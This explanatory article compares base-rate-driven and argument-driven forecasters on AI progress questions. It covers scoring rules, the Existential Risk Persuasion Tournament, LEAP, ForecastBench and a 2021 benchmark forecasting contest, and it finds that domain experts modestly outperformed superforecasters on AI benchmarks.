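# How Argument-Driven and Base-Rate-Driven Forecasters Have Fared on AI Progress Questions

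## Two ways of forecasting and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress are numerical predictions of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date, or what effects they will have. Some are probabilities, such as a 30% chance that an AI system passes a certain exam by 2027. Others are ranges for a quantity, such as a test score or a company's spending on computers. Forecasters include AI researchers, hobbyists on public forecasting websites, and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. A question has resolved once its date arrives and the answer is clear, and anyone can then score the forecasts against the outcome.

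Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. But people deciding whose estimate to believe can look at how the same forecasters scored on questions that have resolved, and at what sort of reasoning did well there.

Forecasters of AI tend to be either argument-driven or base-rate-driven. An argument-driven forecaster relies mainly on reasons specific to AI, such as the gains to expect from larger models or new training methods. A base-rate-driven forecaster relies mainly on how often similar events have happened, and adjusts a little for the case at hand. Psychologists call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. The set of similar cases is called the reference class, or comparison class, and the frequency of an event within it is the base rate.

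### One question, two answers

Much of the evidence about AI forecasting concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI systems. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Each has one final answer, so a program can mark it right or wrong. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%.

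In Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had to forecast three years ahead. In a simpler version with invented numbers, a new maths benchmark has just come out, the best system scores 7%, and forecasters must predict the best score in two years.

The base-rate-driven forecaster lists twenty earlier benchmarks on which the first scores were low. On a typical one, the best score rose 20 points in two years, and on two of the twenty it rose more than 50, so she forecasts 27%, with a 10% chance of a score above 57%. The argument-driven forecaster notes that companies are about to train models on far more mathematical text, that models do better when they write out their working, and that the next generation will use ten times the computing power. These factors did not all apply at once to any of the twenty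 earlier benchmarks, so he forecasts 55%.

Both answers have a weakness. Hers depends on which benchmarks she lists, and twenty from the last three years might give a typical rise of 35 points. He relies on a series of reasons that he can't check until the two years are up, and one of them can be wrong even if the argument is persuasive.

Trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series forward at its past rate, doesn't belong wholly to either style. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% over the past year. A forecaster who adds ten points a year expects 40% in two years, while one who doubles the score each year expects 80%. Both forecasts fit the series, so choosing between them requires either a comparison with how scores on other benchmarks rose from 20%, or an argument, such as a reason to expect a larger gain next year than last year. A new benchmark has no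 past scores, so the forecaster has to use a series from elsewhere.

Researchers have also treated trend extrapolation as a separate method. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecasting course that, in its first year, taught "comparison classes" and "historical trends" as separate principles, with advice to use past data cautiously under the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest of superforecasters and domain experts, whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of a subject and not for past accuracy. The institute compared both groups with an algorithm that extended the current trend.

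### Why base rates earned their reputation

Base rates owe their good reputation largely to forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2010 onwards. A 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) quote two answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Only the second answer contains a frequency that a forecaster could turn into a rough probability.

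The Good Judgment Project, a university team, won the first large tournament. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the project beat the simple average of the crowd through training, teamwork, elite teams of top performers and better ways of combining forecasts. Base rates were therefore one factor among several, and were taught in the training. Chang and colleagues report on four yearly contests between 2011 and 2015, in which the project randomly assigned volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no course. The course taught people to find a comparison class and its base rate, update on new evidence, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had better accuracy scores in every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

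In the fourth year, the trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which of ten principles from their course each written explanation used. Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores. Principles about politics, such as knowing the power players, made no measurable difference as a group. Chang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the course taught the principles together.

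Another of their results receives less attention. In the first year, a separate group took "scenario training", which taught them to question assumptions, find the main causes at work and imagine best and worst cases. This is much closer to argument than to base rates. The group beat untrained forecasters by 11%, against 10% for those who learned about comparison classes, so careful thinking about the case did as well in the only direct trial of the two kinds of teaching.

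Karvetski and colleagues also trained a program to estimate whether a written rationale used a comparison class, and correlated each forecaster's average with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online forecasters in the 2019 tournament, and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, which included 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters on 481 questions. These are small to medium effects. Weighing opposing considerations predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

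*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, and the better forecasters stayed better over two years. The predictors of accuracy included both training in probability and knowledge of politics, which suggests that knowing the subject helped too.

A retrospective example from Chang and colleagues shows that base rates are useful but depend on the reference class chosen. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, and a commission later found that it had none. Eight of 194 countries had or probably had nuclear weapons, a base rate of 4%. Counting chemical and biological weapons raises it to 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to 17%. Any of these rates should have made the analysts more cautious.

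These results may carry over only partly to AI. Questions in these tournaments ran for weeks or months, and those in the 2019 contest stayed open for 97 days on average. Of that contest's 399 questions, 279 were about politics and international relations and only 15 were about technology, with a nuclear accident and a telecoms merger as the published examples. Over three months, most governments stay in power and most pending treaties stay unsigned, and there are many similar past cases to count. A benchmark released last spring has few comparable cases, and the best score on it may change a lot before the question closes. The tournaments therefore give good reason to start from base rates when a fitting reference class exists, but much less reason to trust them when forecasters must argue about what the class is.

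### How the scores work

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Chang and colleagues used the original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, their second-year averages of 0.39 for untrained forecasters and 0.34 for trained ones correspond to about 0.20 and 0.17 on the more common scale.

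The Brier score is a "proper" rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and it differs from the Brier score most where someone called an event nearly impossible and it happened anyway:

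| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The last two forecasters have almost the same Brier score, but the one who said 1% gave the event ten times the probability that the one who said 0.1% did. That ratio is the Bayes factor, the natural measure of how far a result should shift trust from one forecaster to another. Bayes factors multiply across independent questions. If one person gave 30% and another 10% to each of three surprising results, the combined factor is 27. But if the questions were about scores on three language benchmarks, a single jump in the quality of language models could have settled all three, and the combined factor would then be closer to 3.

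Many AI questions have numerical answers, and forecasters spread probability over the possible values. One simple measure of accuracy is the probability a forecaster placed on the range containing the actual result. Suppose someone gives 50% to a score below 20, 30% to a score from 20 to 40, 15% to one from 40 to 60 and 5% to anything higher. If the result is 50, the measure is 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports XPT accuracy on AI benchmarks this way. The measure depends on how finely the values are divided into ranges, so it is comparable between two groups only if both are given the same ranges. It also doesn't account for near misses.

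The continuous ranked probability score takes account of how far a forecast is from the result. For each possible value, it compares the forecaster's probability that the answer is at or below that value with 0 if the value is below the result and 1 otherwise. It squares the gaps and adds them up along the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to 40 and 60, and the result is 60. Between 40 and 60 the gap is 0.5, so the score is 0.25 times 20, which is 5. A forecaster who was certain of 50 has a gap of 1 over ten points and scores 10. When a forecaster is certain of one value, the score is the distance between that value and the result.

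The same forecast can look good under one score and bad under another. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the forecasters' combined median was 76.3, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7 and 79.5, and the result was 69.6. The median missed by under seven points, a respectable error. If the question had been whether the result would pass 70, the same forecast would have implied at least a 75% chance of "yes" and received a Brier score of 0.56 or worse.

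Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can mislead in another way. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions, and five of the events asked about happen. The first forecaster says 5% every time. Her calibration is perfect and her Brier score of 0.0475 looks excellent, but her forecasts don't show which events to expect. The second says 80% on ten questions, which include all five events that happen, and 0% on the rest. He is overconfident and badly calibrated, since only half of his ten came true, but his forecasts are far more useful. His Brier score is 0.034, better by only 0.0135. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that calibration can penalise useful forecasts and that Brier scores put too much weight on questions with a high base rate.

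Forecasters in tournaments usually choose their own questions, and someone who picks easy ones will have a low Brier score without much skill. Chang and colleagues therefore compared each score with the average on the same question. For the 2019 contest, Karvetski and colleagues compared each score with that of a combined forecast from the same day.

### Groups in place of styles

Studies of AI forecasts mostly compare superforecasters with domain experts. Neither group is selected for how its members forecast, so membership alone doesn't show that superforecasters rely on base rates or that experts rely on arguments. The Good Judgment Project promoted the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental condition to superforecaster based on accuracy, regardless of method.

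The text analysis by Karvetski and colleagues is consistent with this. Trained and untrained forecasters differed clearly in their use of comparison classes. Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams differed much less, and not at all when the ordinary teams knew that judges would grade their reasoning. Superforecasters stood out more for setting opposing considerations against each other, which a person can do as easily with arguments as with frequencies.

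Forecasters mix the two methods even where history supplies a usable base rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the XPT, the record of past plagues implies roughly a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100. The experts in the tournament said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. The post attributes these lower forecasts to improvements in medicine since most of those plagues, which is an argument about the case at hand. If so, both groups started from a base rate and lowered it because of an argument, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

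To show that a group reasoned in a certain way, a study needs evidence about the reasoning as well as the numbers. Asking people afterwards how they reasoned is a poor substitute for analyzing what they wrote. When forecasters in the Good Judgment Project ticked a box to report using a comparison class, their ticks correlated at only 0.29 with the program's measure of comparison-class use in their text. The ticks also predicted accuracy about half as well as the text did (0.15 against 0.33).

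Rationales written at the time of the forecast are better evidence, and the XPT collected many. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes the reasons teams gave for their numbers. Among the words that Karvetski and colleagues' program relied on most were "year", "last", "average" and "highest", which would appear just as readily in a trend extrapolation. So human readers would have to mark base rates, trends and AI-specific arguments separately, preferably without knowing who wrote each rationale. Even then, a forecaster may settle on a number first and find the reasons later.

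An experiment would avoid that problem. Following the scenario trial in the Good Judgment Project's first year, researchers would randomly assign people to reason from comparison classes or from causes, then score both groups on the same AI questions. Without such an experiment, changes in forecasts can help show which method a group uses. If a laboratory announces a promising new training method but no new scores, an argument-driven group should revise its forecast at once, while a base-rate-driven group should hardly change its forecast until results come in.

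Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the first generation of forecasting tournaments focused on objective accuracy and treated explanations as secondary. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made the same point in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said the Good Judgment Project's work showed that ordinary people could match or perhaps beat experts in some domains, but did not examine the quality of their explanations.

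## Panels in which superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to address this neglect of explanations. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues had argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. When the XPT opened three months later, its organisers asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions and offered money for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Enough of the questions have now resolved to compare the two groups on AI progress.

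### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, and the experts typically came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree on which was which. Two analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled disagreements. A reader quotes the tournament report's description of this procedure in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

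*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and the combined team debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. After a fourth stage, forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

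The teams debated 59 questions, which the institute counts as 172, apparently because many required separate forecasts for several dates. One participant recalled that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions to concentrate on and encouraged people to look at more.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Such prizes can't work for questions about 2100, so for the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. If the experts' median on a question is 6%, a superforecaster who predicted that it would be 5% earns more than one who predicted 20%. People who can predict the other group's answer have probably understood its reasons, but if that group agrees on a wrong answer, the method rewards people for predicting the wrong answer. The organisers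 also gave prizes for written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

On numerical questions, such as the best MATH score in 2024, participants gave the five values they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Someone who gives 70 as her 75th percentile and 80 as her 95th has put a 20% chance on a result between 70 and 80. How much she put between 75 and 85 depends on the curve an analyst draws through her five points. The percentage also depends on the width of the range, so a forecaster who gave 20% to the range containing the result may have done quite well, while 20% on a yes-or-no question that came out "yes" is a poor forecast. The ratio of two groups' percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

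### Four AI results that surprised both groups

The Forecasting Research Institute singled out four AI questions in its review of the tournament. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

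The table gives the probability each group placed on the result that occurred, and the Bayes factor between them.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

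The experts did better on all four questions, but they still underestimated AI progress. AI systems scored higher on the three benchmarks than either group had expected, and the experts had given the Olympiad result only an 8.6% chance.

Multiplying the four Bayes factors gives about 65. Taken at face value, that would make someone who initially thought either group equally likely to be the better guide to AI benchmarks about 98% confident in the experts. But the four results are far from independent, since better language models contributed to all of them. If one underlying surprise determined all four, the evidence amounts to roughly one typical factor, a little under 3, and the same person would be about 74% confident. The Olympiad result probably adds some evidence beyond the other three, because it came later and writing proofs is a different task from giving short answers. A fair combined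 factor is well below 65 but still favours the experts.

Private information complicates the comparison. One participant later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew the score of OpenAI's GPT-4, months before the public did. There is no sign that others with such knowledge answered anyway. But people who work in AI also hear rumours and unpublished results that are not strictly secret, and an expert who forecasts well because of them has shown access to information rather than better reasoning.

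### Why the two groups tied over all 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of participants to the 57th. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

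The climate questions are part of the explanation. Both groups expected too much progress on them, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

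On AI and on these two climate questions, the experts predicted faster technological change than the superforecasters did. The climate and AI specialists were different people, so a shared view of technology in general probably isn't the reason. More likely, people join a field partly because they expect it to progress, and then hear about its promising results. That optimism made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' forecasts less accurate. If this explanation is right, the AI experts deserve less credit for insight than the table suggests, because specialists in a field that went on to disappoint would have been optimistic too.

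Averaging across questions also hides the AI results. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. That is a wide gap for a single question, but averaged over 38 questions it is only 0.003, which small differences on other questions can easily cancel.

Many of the other questions were about rare events that didn't occur, so they give little evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to some nuclear incident, an expert gives 4%, and nothing happens. The superforecaster was closer, but the Bayes factor in her favour is only 0.99 divided by 0.96, or 1.03. It would take about 33 such questions to offset one AI question with a factor of 2.8 in the expert's favour. Someone choosing forecasters for a broad mix of world events over two or three years can therefore treat the XPT as a tie, but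 for AI capabilities it is better read as a modest win for the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because so many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

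The no-change rule is the crudest form of base-rate reasoning, since it relies on most things staying as they are. It would have done badly on the AI questions. The best score on MATH was about 50% by July 2022, and the rule would have predicted the same score for 2024. So a single method can beat most individuals over 38 questions and still fail on the ones where forecasters of AI disagree most.

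The trend rule's implications for AI are less clear. The MATH record had recently gone from 7% to 50%, and a straight line through those two scores soon passes 100%, which is impossible. A forecaster who extends the series must therefore judge how it will flatten as it nears 100%. The rule requires no such judgement for a quantity that changes slowly and steadily, such as the share of electricity from solar and wind.

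Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, a gain more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Superforecasters and experts were both clearly informed, and about equally so on most of these questions, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

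### What the participants' reasons show about their style

In the first round of MATH forecasts, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%, so they saw only a 5% chance that any system would score higher. At about the time those forecasts were due, Google researchers published Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which raised the record to 50%. A forecaster who knew about Minerva and still stopped at 55% would have been expecting almost no progress for two years, so most of the superforecasters probably hadn't seen the result or had run short of time before the deadline. Their low forecasts are therefore not clear evidence that base rates failed. The experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, but that may only mean that they had seen the Minerva result.

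Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later rounds but still finished below the experts, whose final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. This gap is better evidence of a difference in judgement, because everyone in the merged teams could have known about Minerva by October. But it doesn't show whether the difference came from base rates. A superforecaster might have reasoned that scores rarely jump twice in a short time, or might have thought that language models would struggle with the harder problems.

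Sceptics in the tournament used both kinds of reasoning. One superforecaster who expected large effects from AI recalled that many others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. They were reasoning from the history of AI booms, in which the base rate of disappointment was high. Another participant had a doubt specific to the technology, because he thought it a mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. The first superforecaster pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built a mathematical theory of causation, and reported that the participant then thought the problem looked solvable. The sceptics who relied on past disappointments wanted a reason why this boom was different, and the superforecaster said he never found a way to get them to look closely enough.

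Base rates could also point towards faster progress. One written rationale cited an earlier forecasting contest on MATH, where forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, as a reason not to underestimate progress again. This is an outside-view argument that uses past AI forecasts as the reference class and their errors as the base rate. It would have helped superforecasters, and it was available to all of them before the final round.

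The experts weren't all reasoning from arguments about AI either. One of them, a biologist, wrote that on AI questions he "just went with what everyone else was predicting". His answers affect comparisons that pool all the experts, but not the experts' figures in the table if the institute scored only AI specialists there. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch. Its experts' column includes specialists from outside AI because few AI specialists had answered. About two-thirds of the experts in that column were AI specialists or generalists in existential risk.

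The same comparison gives an unexpected result on spending. Epoch put the cost of the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, at $60 million. Experts agreed, and superforecasters said $35 million. On how fast that spending would grow, however, the two groups were close to each other and far from Epoch:

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
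| Growth per year | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Implied growth over five years | 4 to 26 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.3 to 2.4 times |

The last row compounds the yearly rates. Experts knew better than superforecasters what companies were already spending, but they expected nearly as sharp a slowdown. If the experts had been forecasting mainly from reasons to expect larger models, their growth figures should have been much closer to Epoch's. On a related question about computing for AI in 2030, the experts started far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The discussion seems to have made the experts more cautious about one of the main drivers of AI progress.

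One question asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread among domain experts roughly tripled. A few extreme answers could account for most of the experts' increase, since the standard deviation is very sensitive to outliers. Even so, the experts disagreed with one another a great deal, and an average of their forecasts doesn't describe any single way of reasoning. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed it by 2030, when the next wave of questions resolves, and experts gave 9%.

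### Who took part, and how hard they tried

Most critics of the tournament have focused on the experts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are used to entering forecasting contests, but spending a summer debating the end of the world with strangers is an unusual commitment for a busy academic. The experts who agreed and stayed may therefore be unusually open to strange ideas, including ones about AI. According to the tournament report, the experts who signed up were not a representative sample of their fields.

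The experts also came disproportionately from effective altruism, a movement focused on doing good as effectively as possible, many of whose members worry about AI. About 42% of experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This matters most for the tournament's extinction estimates, but it also affects the short-run comparison, because people in the movement had been reading arguments for rapid AI progress for years. The expert group is therefore a less representative sample of AI researchers but a somewhat better stand-in for argument-driven forecasters. Its stronger results on benchmarks may be better evidence about people who took those arguments seriously than about AI researchers in general.

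Some participants doubted that all the superforecasters were genuine. One wrote that the organisers seemed to have wrongly counted him as one, and another concluded from the answers he saw that selection had not been very strict. Several described careless work. In their accounts, one forecaster gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and another estimated that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. One participant guessed that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

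Others said the format wore them down. One participant who tried to do the job properly spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had a dozen mostly anonymous members, and he thought three to five would have worked better. Another wanted voice calls because a written comment thread had never changed his mind on something so complicated. The superforecaster who had argued with the sceptics would have dropped most of the 59 questions and spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

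One participant thought the sceptics hadn't looked closely enough at AI, while another thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with the substantial criticisms of their position.

There are reasonable replies to the charge of low effort. Most of the published comparisons use medians, which a handful of absurd answers barely move. Participants as a whole also did far better than the educated public, which would be hard to explain if most of them had entered numbers at random. Karger also points to a later project in which 22 people, chosen because they were either very worried or very sceptical about AI, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. He thought they understood one another's arguments well by the end, but their views hardly moved. If more time and a better format had been what the XPT lacked,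 that project should have produced more agreement.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the same lack of movement in the XPT itself. After four months of discussion, with payments for good arguments, both sides' forecasts of the threats to humanity were roughly where they had started. They attribute this to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, more so when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The benchmark forecasts fell within the period in which participants expected to be checked, so both groups may have been at their most careful on these questions, and the argument-driven participants may have differed least from the others.

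The criticisms weaken any claim that the XPT measured the best that superforecasters or AI researchers can do. They matter less for the finding that AI progress surprised superforecasters more than it surprised AI experts. Laziness alone would have produced vague forecasts with a lot of probability on high scores, but the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts were confident and low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

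The XPT stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022, and many participants would surely have given different answers after ChatGPT came out. LEAP, which the same institute began in 2025, avoids this problem by putting new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. Readers can therefore see whether a group changes its mind as AI systems improve. LEAP's questions also look less far ahead than the XPT's, and some will have answers soon.

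One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming competition problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% on its hardest problems for 2026, but the best result soon reached 33%, so the experts had again underestimated AI, this time by more than half. There were only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. A system with a true 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck, and the chance is higher when the record is the best of several systems' scores. The experts probably did underestimate AI, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how large the error was.

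A second question used the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes 80% of the time. LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, and by May the record was already 3.1 hours. The forecasts will probably prove too low, because the record had been rising quickly and they allow it to grow by only about an eighth in the remaining seven months.

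The two forecasts are only six minutes apart, whereas in 2022 superforecasters and experts gave the AI results probabilities that differed by a factor of two or more. Better information may partly explain the closer agreement. METR publishes a series of measurements that anyone can extrapolate, and forecasters of both kinds tend to give similar answers when they start from the same chart. In the summer of 2022 the MATH record had just jumped, and there was no steady series to extrapolate. Superforecasters may also have learned from the XPT's surprises and become more willing to expect rapid change. In either case, a question on which forecasts nearly coincide is little help in judging which way of reasoning is better, though it can still show that everyone underestimated progress.

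A third question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, which scores AI systems on predictions of future events and compares them with superforecasters. The fifth wave of LEAP, published on 23 February 2026, put this question to superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute's summary and the full report gave different impressions of the answers, and "bullish" was the wrong word for what superforecasters had said. Good Judgment, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint about the summary against the full report.

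By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. The comparison included systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. The institute concluded that the results were more consistent with the systems matching superforecasters than beating them, and cautioned that this might change as more questions resolve. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none, particularly given the wide margins of error that the institute reported.

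Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison on different grounds. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. To compare scores from different periods, the institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was, and Good Judgment argues that this estimate becomes less reliable every month. The objection is fair, because superforecasters might do better or worse in 2026 than in 2024, especially if they now use AI systems themselves. The institute has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which superforecasters and AI systems would answer questions from the same period.

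## A benchmark contest with published reasoning

In August 2021, a year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays generalist forecasters for accuracy. One XPT participant cited this contest as a warning not to underestimate AI. In July 2022 Steinhardt added his own forecasts and published his reasons for them. A year later he reviewed which of his arguments had held up, as well as how accurate his numbers were.

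### What the paid forecasters expected

Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest included Something Something v2, which tests how well systems recognise actions in short videos, and a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. That version tests whether a system still labels a picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool it. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of the four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part and shared $5,000 per benchmark across all four years.

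Steinhardt described their methods as a mix of base rates, trend extrapolation, expert opinion and thinking about possible surprises. They therefore stand in only loosely for base-rate-driven forecasters. These were their forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
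| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The group's median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so the result came about three years earlier than they had forecast. On the altered pictures, however, they had expected more progress than researchers made.

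Minerva, the model behind the jump on MATH, began as PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google trained it further on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the mathematical notation that earlier datasets often left out. Minerva wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. This majority voting added almost 17 points to its score.

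Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved. If it had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong a year later, because their median forecast for June 2023 was 21%. The size of their first-year error was therefore partly luck, but they would have underestimated progress whichever day Google published.

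AI specialists had done no better. Steinhardt, who had hired the generalist forecasters, was further off than they were. When the contest opened in 2021, he was surprised that they expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included that score. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

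A well-chosen base rate might have helped. On LAMBADA, a test in which systems guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. One reader raised this example after the results came in and acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. But forecasters already had a reason to leave more room for a jump, because researchers had tried very few systems on MATH by mid-2021.

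Hypermind's interface may also have made the forecasts too confident, because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

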